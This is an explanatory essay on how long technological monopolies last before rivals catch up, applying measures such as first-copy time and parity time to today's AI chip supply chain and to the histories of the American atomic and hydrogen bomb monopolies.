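# How Long Technological Monopolies Lasted Before Rivals Matched Them

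## What a technological monopoly is and how to measure its length

A technological monopoly is a period in which one country, firm or alliance can make something its rivals cannot. The United States had one in the atomic bomb from 1945, and the Dutch company ASML has one today in the machines that print the finest patterns on computer chips. A monopoly ends when a rival makes the same thing. Monopolies have varied widely in length, and writers count the years differently.

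Governments now care how long technological monopolies last because a few firms in a few countries control AI chip production. According to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, ASML alone builds extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, the Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90 percent of the advanced packaging that joins the parts of an AI chip, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supplies it with data. The United States and its allies bar China from buying much of this technology, and China is trying to build it at home.

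Estimates of how long rivals will take to catch up vary widely. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, put China 10 to 15 years behind in advanced chipmaking because it lacks EUV, according to 凤凰网's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026), a Chinese news report from November whose title means "How far is China from an EUV machine?" A month earlier, Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, described China as touting a breakthrough in EUV. Futurum's consultancy analysis *Escape Velocity* puts the gap in HBM at "one cycle, not one decade". Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from counting different things.

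### Monopoly and chokepoint

In economics, a monopoly is the sole seller of a distinctive product (White, 2013, *Monopoly and Dominant Firms*). A sole seller has no technological monopoly if competitors could make the product next year. Conversely, the three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) compete with one another, but together they can hold a technological monopoly over a country that cannot make HBM.

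A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that they can cut others off. The word used to mean a narrow sea passage, such as the Strait of Hormuz or the Suez Canal, as the Wilson Center's *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power* recounts. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) gave it its current political sense, in which a state with authority over the central nodes of a network can shut its adversaries out. Its cases were bank messaging and the internet, not chips.

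A country can have a technological monopoly without controlling a chokepoint, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe (2020) distinguish between goods that a state has to keep buying and technologies, such as nuclear weapons and stealth aircraft, that it does not. Before the First World War, Germany had to keep buying nitrates for explosives. Chile produced almost 80 percent of the world's supply, and the British blockade cut Germany off from it. The American monopoly on the bomb did not cut anyone off from a supply they depended on. EUV machines are both a technological monopoly and a chokepoint, because other firms cannot make them and chipmakers must keep buying them.

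Akimitsu also explains why a chokepoint does more harm by cutting off supply than by raising prices. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ percent. For gallium, a metal that chips need in tiny amounts, θ is close to zero, so even a steep price rise hardly matters, but production stops without the metal.

The same paper scores each layer of the AI supply chain on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the market shares and reaches 10,000 when there is a single supplier. EUV lithography scores 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100 and HBM 4,174. American antitrust agencies call anything above 1,800 highly concentrated. The index measures concentration at one moment, so duration needs separate measures. A monopolist scores 10,000 whether its rival will succeed next year or in thirty years.

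### Three ways to count the years

First-copy time is the number of years from the leader's first working example to the rival's first. Parity time is the number of years until the rival matches the leader's current quantity or quality. The time gap is the number of years since the leader was at the rival's current level.

A rival can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. The city government of Hangzhou recently announced China's first commercial electron-beam lithography machine, with a reported precision of 0.6 nanometres (billionths of a metre) and a line width of 8 nanometres. *Breakthroughs or Boasts*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the machine suits laboratories and prototypes but cannot supply a factory making chips in volume, because an electron beam draws a circuit point by point, while an EUV machine projects a whole pattern at once. China therefore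 has a working machine with high reported precision but is nowhere near parity on output.

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could be described as at a quarter of the American company Nvidia's level, at a twenty-fifth, or four years behind, depending on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, so Huawei will make about a quarter as many. To compare their computing power, Epoch AI converts both totals into H100-equivalents, units equal to one Nvidia H100 chip of 2022. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 of these and Nvidia's to 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4 percent. The gap is wider on this measure because each Nvidia chip is also nearly seven times as powerful on paper. Huawei's newest chip has about half the arithmetic performance of the H100, which Epoch AI interprets as a four-year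 gap.

The comparison also changes when price is included. Epoch AI finds that if Huawei's chip costs $20,000 and Nvidia's costs $40,000, the two may offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar. For some AI work, memory bandwidth matters more than arithmetic speed.

People often confuse the time gap with parity time, as in the report of Fouquet's remarks. According to the body of the article, Chinese chipmaking lags the frontier by 10 to 15 years, which is a time gap. According to the full headline, China still has 10 to 15 years of catching up to do, which is a parity time. The parity time does not follow from the time gap, because a rival 12 years behind might catch up in six years if it knows which path works, or never catch up if the leader keeps moving.

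### From years to ratios

When a technology improves by steady doubling, a time gap converts directly into a gap in capability:

ratio = 2^(time gap / doubling time)

If the leader doubles every *d* years and the rival is where the leader was *g* years ago, the leader has doubled *g/d* times since then and is ahead by a factor of 2^(*g/d*).

In an invented example, a leader's chips double in power every two years and a rival is four years behind. The leader's chips have doubled twice since they were as powerful as the rival's are now, so they are four times as powerful, at 100 units against 25. If the rival's chips also double every two years, the figures two years later are 200 and 50. The ratio and the time gap are unchanged, though the difference in units has grown from 75 to 150. If the rival's chips stop improving instead, the ratio doubles every two years. If they double every year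 while the leader's still take two, the rival catches up after four years.

How much a given number of years matters therefore depends on the speed of the technology:

| Time gap | Leader doubles every year | Leader doubles every 2 years | Leader doubles every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4× | 2× | 1.3× |
| 4 years | 16× | 4× | 1.7× |
| 10 years | 1,024× | 32× | 4× |

Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, but it also expects the ratio between them to grow from about 7 to about 17.5 by 2027. Under the formula, both can be true if Nvidia is speeding up. A ratio of 7 at a gap of four years implies that Nvidia's performance doubles about every 17 months, while a ratio of 17.5 at three to four years implies doubling every nine to twelve months. The calculation is rough because Epoch AI took the ratio from 4-bit arithmetic and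 the time gap from 8-bit arithmetic, but it is clear enough that the implied doubling time is getting shorter.

When the leader's progress on a measure has nearly stopped, a rival ten years behind may be close in practice. For example, the cost of a transistor, the tiny switch from which chips are built, fell on schedule until about 2012 and then levelled off, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026).

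### Where the clock starts

Suppose a leader builds its first machine in 2000, a rival decides to build one in 2010, the leader's government cuts off sales in 2019, and the rival succeeds in 2025. The monopoly lasted 25 years, the rival's effort took 15 years, and the rival succeeded six years after the cut-off. All three figures are correct, so an advocate can choose the one that best supports their case.

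First-copy time starts at the leader's first working example because that date is usually the easiest to establish. However, this counts years in which nobody else was trying, and a monopoly that lasted because no one wanted the technology is weak evidence that it is hard to copy. Starting at the cut-off can leave out years of earlier work. CSIS notes, for example, that China had named lithography a strategic technology well before the American controls. EUV has no clean cut-off at all, because ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

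The end date also depends on what counts as a rival's first working example, and that choice can change the monopoly's measured length by years. China has reportedly built partial EUV prototypes, but CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) judges them most likely far from reliable or fully functional.

### Reference classes and base rates

Past monopolies can inform a forecast only if they resemble the present one. Forecasters use the term "reference class" for the past cases they judge similar enough, and "base rate" for how often, or how fast, something happened in those cases.

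The standard illustration of forecasting from base rates comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In the 1970s he led a team writing a school textbook on decision making, and its members guessed that the job would take between one and a half and two and a half years. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman says he then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. About 40 percent had never finished, and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The book took eight more years. Kahneman called the accuracy of that forecast a fluke, but he defended the general method of starting from the base rate and then adjusting for what is special about the case.

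The 40 percent matters as much as the seven to ten years. An average taken only from countries that copied a technology makes monopolies look shorter than they are, because it leaves out the countries that gave up and those still trying.

Choosing the reference class is the hard part. As the essay *Multitudinous outside views* points out, deciding which events are similar is itself a judgement about the case. For Chinese EUV, this choice nearly determines the forecast. Grouping it with the atomic bomb, which the Soviet Union copied in four years, makes a Chinese machine look close. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) instead uses the history of ASML, which draws on 5,100 suppliers and builds EUV machines with more than 100,000 components each. That history gives an anchor of the late 2030s for commercial-scale Chinese EUV.

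Kahneman advised using several reference classes and comparing the results, according to Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023). If the results agree, the forecast is probably about right; otherwise, the forecaster has more thinking to do.

### How a chip is made

Making a chip starts with design, the work of laying out billions of components in software. Many companies, including Nvidia, only design chips and hire others to make them. A factory that makes chips is called a fab, and a company that runs fabs for other firms is called a foundry. Fabs cost billions of dollars and take several years to build. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, TSMC did 90 percent of the world's advanced chip manufacturing in 2024.

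Machines in the fab build the chip in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers and take hundreds of steps, and each layer must line up with the others to within nanometres, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*.

A lithography machine prints the pattern on each layer of a chip. It shines light through a mask that carries the pattern, and lenses or mirrors shrink the image and focus it on a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The machine then shifts the wafer and prints the next copy. Light of shorter wavelength can print finer detail, so deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines handle the coarser layers and EUV machines, which use a much shorter wavelength, handle the finest. A fab without EUV can still print some fine layers by exposing them several times with DUV, which is called multipatterning. Fouquet pointed out that the extra steps raise costs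 and spoil more chips.

Each generation of chipmaking, called a process node, is named with a number of nanometres, such as 130. The number once gave the size of a chip's smallest features, but it is now a marketing label, and transistor density is a better guide to how advanced a process is. Epoch AI puts the density at about 224 million transistors per square millimetre for the TSMC process that Nvidia's next chips will use, and 113 million for the best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading foundry.

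Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Defects land roughly evenly across the wafer, so a bigger chip is more likely to catch one, and yield falls exponentially with area. At a hypothetical rate of 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 26 percent of 665-square-millimetre chips would have no defects, compared with about 45 percent of 400-square-millimetre chips. The processor pieces in Huawei's 2025 and 2026 flagship chips are roughly these sizes, and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason for the change. A laboratory can announce a new node with very poor yield, but a business cannot sustain itself at that yield, so parity at a node can come years after the first chip.

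An AI chip also needs memory. DRAM is the standard working memory of computers, and HBM consists of DRAM chips stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor, with thousands of fine connections between them. Advanced packaging joins the processor and the stacks into one unit. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) follows one Nvidia chip through the whole supply chain. Nvidia designs the chip, TSMC makes it, one of the three HBM makers supplies the memory, TSMC packages them together, and a contract manufacturer does the assembly. A country that wants to replace that chain has to match every step, and the scarcest step limits its output.

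### Export controls and tacit knowledge

An export control is a legal ban on selling an item or know-how abroad, or a requirement to get a licence first. The effect of a licence requirement depends largely on how officials treat applications. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department moved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with conditions that included independent testing. Geopolitical Monitor's *US Export Controls and China’s Good Enough AI Stack* describes how sales stalled anyway during a prolonged security review while buyers waited. Controls can cover the finished chip or the machines that make it.

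An export control blocks a purchase, but it also gives the buyer a reason to build its own version. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review concludes that Western controls have slowed China in the short term and will probably leave it less dependent on the West later. Fouquet makes a similar argument, though his company earns money from sales to China.

Blueprints alone do not make up for a lost supplier, because much of the skill in making things is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing and documents do not convey. Michael Polanyi, the chemist who introduced the idea, summarized it as "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published by the CIA, gives the example of the cyclotron, an early atom smasher from Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley. Lawrence's group published many papers about it, but other laboratories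 still struggled to build one without a Berkeley student on hand. Livermore, America's second weapons laboratory, had full access to the written knowledge of the first, Los Alamos, but its first two bomb tests fizzled.

Dennis concludes that missing tacit knowledge rarely stops a programme, but makes it fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer. The need for such knowledge can also shrink. Copying DNA by the polymerase chain reaction once needed a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine that does it. ASML's customers likewise buy lithography machines that incorporate decades of skill. Export controls close that route to China, so Chinese engineers have to acquire the skill themselves or hire people who have it.

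## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test in New Mexico, and dropped two more on Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August. No other country had such a weapon until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one in Kazakhstan, so the first-copy time was four years and six weeks. This is one of the best-documented technological monopolies, because American officials spent those years trying to predict when it would end and Russia has since opened many of the Soviet project's files.

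### Forecasts of a Soviet bomb

In the autumn of 1944, before anyone had built an atomic bomb, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who helped run American war science, wrote that the Soviet Union could develop one in three or four years. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, they hoped to prevent an arms race by sharing scientific information under an international body.

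In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, reached a similar figure. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued in *The Franck Report* that the United States could keep neither the science nor the raw material to itself. Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts by 1940, and the Soviet Union, with a fifth of the world's land, was very likely to have uranium. They thought other nations might need "three or four years to overcome our present head start" and eight or ten to draw even. The first figure is close to a first-copy time and the second is a parity time, a distinction few other forecasters of the period made.

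General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, expected a much longer monopoly. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, quotes three estimates that Groves gave in late 1945. In September he said seven to ten years at a normal peacetime effort. In October he told the House of Representatives five to twenty years, depending on how hard the other country tried. In November he told the Senate that the Soviets, working in complete secrecy, would need 15 to 20 years, "more likely the latter". The acting secretary of war, Robert Patterson, in *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs*, passed President Truman an estimate of "from four to twenty years".

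Groves doubted Soviet industry more than Soviet physics. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, recounts how Groves consulted the companies behind the American plants. An official at DuPont, which built the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington state, told him that Soviet mechanics had let machinery "pound itself to death" at an ammonia plant the company built in Moscow. A Union Carbide executive thought a Soviet plant for separating uranium by gaseous diffusion would take at least ten years. DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, said the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plant like Hanford, even with the basic plans. Carpenter's estimate was close, since the Soviet Union made its first plutonium metal in mid-1949. In 1948, Groves still wrote that the Soviets could not have built a bomb within a decade even with complete blueprints.

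Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, notes that American intelligence forecasts of the first Soviet bomb became more precise but less accurate. In October 1946, analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, they had settled on the later end of that range. The CIA's memorandum to the president, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, called mid-1950 the earliest date "remotely possible" and mid-1953 the most probable. The analysts repeated the mid-1953 estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. According to Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, they repeated it again three weeks after the test, three days before Truman announced that the test had taken place.

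| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | autumn 1944 | 1947–48 |
| Franck's committee | June 1945 | 1948–49 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960–65 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | January 1951 |
| CIA | July 1948 | mid-1953; mid-1950 at the earliest |
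| *Actual test* | | *August 1949* |

Gordin notes that people with more access to secrets tended to predict a longer monopoly, and that their estimates were less accurate. One secret was that Groves had cornered almost all the world's known uranium. Gordin also thinks that many forecasters never defined what they were forecasting. "Having the bomb" could mean knowing how to make one, running a reactor, testing a device or holding a stockpile, so people could keep saying "five years" in 1945, 1947 and 1949 without noticing that the date kept moving.

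### The Soviet project, step by step

An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of uranium-235 or plutonium, whose atoms can split in a runaway chain reaction. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. Nuclear reactors make plutonium out of ordinary uranium. A country therefore has to find uranium ore, build a separation plant or a reactor, and design a device that brings the material together fast enough to explode.

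Soviet physicists were working on chain reactions before the war. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, the historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, said that Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated in 1941 that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of material, a figure of the same order as the one that had persuaded the British government to go ahead. Most of the work stopped after Germany invaded that June.

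That October a Soviet spy in London passed on the secret British report, which judged a bomb possible within a few years. Soviet leaders did not act on it. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin did not order research until 28 September 1942. The physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge of it, but Holloway calculates that the project had about a thousand people or fewer by early 1945, and in May Kurchatov and Beria asked for only 400 more. Soviet scientists knew enough to do much more, but the war left them without enough staff or materials, and their leaders did not yet care much about the bomb.

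On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that turned the Soviet atomic project into a crash programme. It set up a special committee to direct the work and an agency to manage the plants. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense. According to official figures, more than 600,000 people were involved in 1951. About 200,000 of them mined uranium in Eastern Europe, and more than 100,000 prospected and mined in the Soviet Union. Over 200,000 worked in construction, and about 100,000 in the weapons laboratory and the plants.

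In Gordin's view, Groves correctly identified what would slow the Soviets down, but judged them by what an economy could do under normal circumstances. Gordin notes that Stalin could strip factories from Central and Eastern Europe and let an impoverished population go without. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of Holloway's book, also describes an unlimited supply of prisoners from the labour camps.

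After August 1945, the supply of uranium determined how fast the Soviet Union could build a bomb. The country had hardly prospected for uranium, and its leaders did not know where they would get enough. Groves had organised a trust that bought 97 percent of the world's known supply, mostly from the Belgian Congo. American ore could be 50 percent uranium or more, while some Soviet ore held only 1 or 2 percent. American troops also removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from the part of Germany about to pass to Soviet control.

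The Soviets eased the shortage with uranium from Germany. In 1945 a team that included Khariton found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov estimated that it saved a year in building the first reactor. In 1946 they found large deposits in the Erzgebirge, the mountains on the Czech border of their occupation zone. A State Department note of July 1949 put Soviet production at 570 to 850 tons of oxide a year, of which 470 to 700 came from outside the Soviet Union. Lack of access to the cornered ore delayed the Soviet project, but uranium turned out to be fairly common once countries looked for it.

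The CIA's analysts went wrong mainly in estimating the Soviet uranium supply. They based their figures for Soviet reserves on pre-war geological surveys and assumed that Western restrictions on exporting equipment were working. Meanwhile, a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The whole United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had one plausible use, turning uranium ore into metal, and 30 tons was enough to produce up to 60 tons of metal. According to Steury, the analysts kept their reserve figures anyway and concluded that the Soviet reactors must be short of fuel.

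Kurchatov's team started an experimental reactor in Moscow in December 1946, four years after the Americans started theirs in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The United States took two years and seven months to get from its reactor to its first bomb, and the Soviet Union took two years and eight months. The Soviets were no faster even though they knew a bomb was possible, had a stolen design and had Stalin's full support.

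In June 1947 the CIA's analysts assumed that the Soviets had at best just achieved a chain reaction, as the Americans had in Chicago in 1942. They added the time the Americans had then needed to build a bomb and concluded that the Soviets would have one no earlier than January 1950. Had they known when the Soviet reactor started, the same calculation would have correctly given the summer of 1949. Steury blames them for using American experience as a timeline, but that timeline was sound, and their mistake was the starting date.

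From 1947, the pace of the Soviet bomb project depended on industry. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb that year, and Beria had to write to Stalin that they would miss the date. The CIA heard that the highest Soviet authority was "seriously disturbed by the lack of progress" that summer. A much larger reactor, built in the Urals to make plutonium, started up in mid-1948, but faults soon forced the engineers to shut it down. Holloway, speaking from memory, said it was closed for a year, but the dates hardly leave room for that. The uranium separation plants did worse and produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

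The Soviet bomb tested on 29 August 1949 used plutonium and had a yield of 22 kilotons, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. It had taken four years and nine days from Stalin's decree, about half a year longer than the Manhattan Project, and almost seven years from his first wartime order. Americans were astonished at how quickly the Soviets had built it, although it was two years late by Kurchatov's own schedule.

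### What espionage saved

The most useful spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the American bombs. In September 1945 he reported on American production of uranium-235 and plutonium, and the next month Soviet intelligence sent Beria a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*. He also told the Soviets that plutonium splits spontaneously, which releases stray neutrons that can set off the reaction too early and waste most of the material. Plutonium therefore needs implosion, in which explosives crush it from all sides at once, whereas a uranium bomb can fire one piece into another like a gun. Soviet scientists could not have discovered the spontaneous splitting themselves in 1945 because they had no plutonium to test.

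According to Carnegie Quarterly, Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without foreign intelligence, which would mean that intelligence saved it roughly two to three years. Other estimates are somewhat lower. In November 1950 the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* summarised an interview in which Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, credited Fuchs alone with saving one to two years. In 1994 the Federation of American Scientists mentioned estimates of about two years for all the Western scientists who passed secrets.

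Some former Soviet intelligence officers gave the spies most of the credit for the Soviet bomb. Khariton and Smirnov rejected that claim in *The Khariton version* (1993) and defended the Soviet physicists' role. The CIA's analysts believed until at least 1950 that the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project. But Kurchatov wrote during the war that the intelligence let his team skip many laborious phases of the work.

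The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, doubts that anyone can measure how much time spying saved the Soviets, because they did not fully trust the stolen material and repeated the work themselves. He also points out that most of the labour in making a bomb goes into producing the uranium or plutonium, and that the spies supplied less information about this. Soviet engineers had to work out most of the production processes on their own.

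Holloway's dates are still plausible, because the Soviet project had only one route to a bomb in 1949. Its separation plants had not yet produced enough uranium-235 for a gun-type bomb, so it needed plutonium, and plutonium needed implosion. Holloway says that if enriched uranium had come sooner, the first Soviet bomb would have been a gun-type bomb. Without Fuchs's description of implosion, the designers might have had plutonium in mid-1949 but no working way to use it. Enriched uranium arrived in 1951, the earlier of Holloway's two dates. This suggests that the spies saved time mostly by providing a design before the plutonium was ready. They could do little to shorten the four years it took to find ore and build reactors.

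### Knowing that a bomb works

Franck's committee thought the most valuable secret was that a bomb would work at all. Its members argued that if the United States did not demonstrate one, rivals would join the race late and reluctantly, "on the basis of guesswork". After Hiroshima, many scientists said the secret was out. Time's *International Heads Up* quoted the view that other countries could now produce bombs in two to five years, with help from the Smyth Report, the American government's newly published official account of the project, which outlined the methods that had worked.

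Soviet behaviour supports the committee's view. Soviet intelligence had been collecting reports on Western bomb work since 1941, and by July 1945 Moscow knew that a test was near. But the project remained small until the destruction of Hiroshima persuaded Stalin, two weeks later, to pay for reactors and mines. Steury calls the certainty that a bomb could work an "incalculable advantage" and counts the failure to allow for it among the CIA's mistakes.

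Germany's programme lacked that certainty. The country had some of the world's best physicists, yet Holloway cites an estimate that about 1,000 people worked on its whole project. When the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg in 1942 how much money he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum. Three years later, in British captivity, Heisenberg at first refused to believe the news from Hiroshima. Historians dispute whether he had misjudged the problem or had never wanted to solve it, so the comparison with the Soviet Union is suggestive at best.

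Using a tested design also reduced the Soviets' risk. Khariton, who led the design work, told The Independent that his team had been working on its own bomb but decided to first build the one they "already knew would work". The scientists could have been imprisoned or killed if the test had failed. Beria trusted them so little that, minutes after the explosion, he drove to a Soviet physicist who had watched an American test in 1946 and asked whether the two explosions had looked alike.

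As Wellerstein reconstructs their reply to the scientists, Groves and like-minded generals argued that secrecy could not permanently deny others the bomb, but could make them spend more time and money, because much of the work depended on industrial know-how and tricks of the trade. Both sides had a point. Public proof that the bomb worked led the Soviet project to grow from a thousand people to several hundred thousand, but they still needed four years. The scientists who predicted two to five years had allowed for that delay, while Groves's estimate of it was several times too long.

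### The first copy and parity

Measured by the time to a rival's first copy, the monopoly ended in August 1949. In 1950 the United States had an estimated 299 warheads and the Soviet Union had 5. In 1960 the estimates were 18,638 and 1,605. By 1980, about 35 years after the Trinity test, the Soviet stockpile had become the larger one.

| | United States | Soviet Union | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
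| 1950 | 299 | 5 | 60 to 1 | 294 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 1,605 | 12 to 1 | 17,033 |

Whether the Soviet Union was catching up during the 1950s depends on the measure. The ratio of American to Soviet warheads fell to a fifth of what it had been, while the difference grew almost sixtyfold. The time lag changed much less. In 1950 the Soviet Union had 5 warheads, slightly fewer than the 9 the United States had in 1946, so it was four or five years behind. The ratio that year was 60 to 1 because the American stockpile had grown 33-fold since 1946. In 1960 the Soviet stockpile was between the American stockpiles of 1953, about 1,000 warheads, and 1957, perhaps 5,000, so the lag was three to seven years.

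Franck's committee was right about the first copy, but its forecast of eight or ten years to draw even in warheads was too short by a quarter of a century. The forecast assumed that the Soviet Union would be trying to draw even. Holloway says that Soviet leaders decided to match American numbers only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, chiefly because they thought the Americans would not otherwise treat them as equals. Parity came less than 18 years after that decision.

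The United States had few bombs during its monopoly. Carnegie Quarterly reports that it had 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948, far too few to seriously threaten a country the size of the Soviet Union. Fuchs had told Moscow how small the stockpile was. Uranium-235 and plutonium were slow to make, and Franck's committee had expected a "really substantial stockpile" to take five or six years, by which time the Soviets had a bomb too.

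A later study at the Soviet Union's weapons laboratory, which Holloway describes, concluded that the roughly 1,000 American bombs of 1953 would not have won a war against the Soviet Union, but that the stockpile of 1957, which included hydrogen bombs, could have turned the country into a radioactive desert. If that is right, the American lead had its greatest military value in 1957, eight years after the monopoly ended.

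The monopoly gave the United States little diplomatic leverage either. Some Western officials hoped to use the bomb as a "master card" in negotiations over Eastern Europe, but they never worked out how. Stalin, who did not expect a war soon, deliberately took a hard line to show that the bomb did not frighten him, and in 1948 he blockaded West Berlin while the United States was still the only nuclear power. Losing the monopoly had a larger effect on the Americans. Burr writes that the Soviet test helped prompt NSC 68, the April 1950 government report that called for a massive increase in military spending at a time when the Soviet Union had about five bombs.

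### Britain, France and China

Britain tested its first atomic bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, about 7, 15 and 19 years after the first American test. The first Soviet test came four years after the American one.

The Soviet Union built a bomb before Britain and France did, even though both seemed better placed in scientific knowledge. British scientists had worked inside the Manhattan Project, and Franck's committee judged that they knew as much as the Americans about everything except certain engineering processes. It also expected French physicists to catch up rapidly on the basic science. Yet Britain took three years longer than the Soviet Union, which had lost more than 26 million people in the war and had to steal what the British had helped to develop. Britain, France and China did not put their economies at the service of the bomb as Stalin had, and the time each took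 to build one includes years before its government was trying hard.

Knowledge of the bomb spread in the following decades, but Gordin notes that in almost 80 years no country has built one faster than the Manhattan Project, which took three and a half years. Finding ore and building reactors or separation plants seems to set the minimum time, since each country has to do this work for itself.

In 1946 Bethe and Seitz considered six countries that might build a bomb of their own: Russia, France, China, Argentina, Sweden and Switzerland. They estimated that about five years would be enough. Russia took less time than that, France and China took three or four times as long as the estimate, and the other three have never built one. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China took about 11 years on average, which excludes countries that never succeeded.

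## The hydrogen bomb, 1952 to 1968

On 31 January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test, President Truman ordered American scientists to continue work on the hydrogen bomb, which might be a thousand times as powerful as an atomic bomb. The Soviet government adopted its own hydrogen bomb resolution on 26 February. The two countries began their crash programmes at almost the same time, and the Soviet Union already had reactors, a weapons laboratory and a working atomic bomb. How long the United States then led depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb.

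### Three kinds of bomb

A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms. Fusion joins light atoms, such as forms of hydrogen, and needs temperatures that only a fission explosion could produce in a bomb. The simplest way to use fusion is to add fusion fuel to a fission bomb, which mainly makes the fission more efficient. In a two-stage bomb, a fission explosion sets off a separate fusion stage, which designers can make almost as large as they like.

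The United States carried out the first two-stage test on 1 November 1952 in the Marshall Islands. The explosion released more than 10 megatons, the energy of 10 million tons of TNT. On 8 August 1953, the Soviet premier, Georgi Malenkov, declared that the United States had "no monopoly in the production of the hydrogen bomb". Four days later the Soviet Union tested a bomb of 400 kilotons, about 20 times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki.

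American experts soon argued that the Soviet bomb was not a true hydrogen bomb. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe analysed its fallout and concluded that it had a single stage, with fusion boosting the fission. This design limited how powerful it could be. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, notes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the United States had tested an all-fission bomb of 500 kilotons in November 1952, so the Soviet bomb probably did not match the largest American fission bomb.

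Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, think the Americans were too dismissive of the Soviet bomb, partly for political reasons. In the 1950s, officials who had argued over whether to build the hydrogen bomb had a stake in whether the Soviets were ahead. Fusion supplied only about 20 percent of the Soviet bomb's energy, but the same was true of the American device of 1952. Carson Mark, an American weapons designer, was willing to call the Soviet device a hydrogen bomb: "Want to call that a hydrogen bomb? Well, why not?" However, its design could not be scaled up. Soviet designers spent two years trying to make a multimegaton version and dropped it when they had a better design.

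The American device of 1952 weighed about 80 tons because it needed extensive refrigeration equipment, and its designers never meant it as a weapon. In the 15-megaton Bravo test of 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a design that engineers could readily adapt for aircraft. The Soviet bomb of 1953 was already small enough for a bomber. The Soviet Union tested its first two-stage bomb on 22 November 1955 by dropping it from an aircraft, with its yield deliberately reduced to 1.6 megatons.

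| What counts | United States | Soviet Union | Who led |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test with a fusion reaction | spring 1951 | 12 August 1953 | US by over 2 years |
| First two-stage test | 1 November 1952 | 22 November 1955 | US by 3 years |
| First two-stage design suited to aircraft | 1 March 1954 | 22 November 1955 | US by 21 months |
| First fusion bomb of any kind suited to aircraft | 1 March 1954 | 12 August 1953 | USSR by 6 months |
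| First fusion bomb dropped from an aircraft | 1956 | 6 November 1955 | USSR |

The often-quoted American lead of nine months, from November 1952 to August 1953, compares a two-stage American device with a different kind of Soviet bomb. Comparing similar devices gives a lead of about two or three years, unless the criterion is having a weapon that an aircraft could carry.

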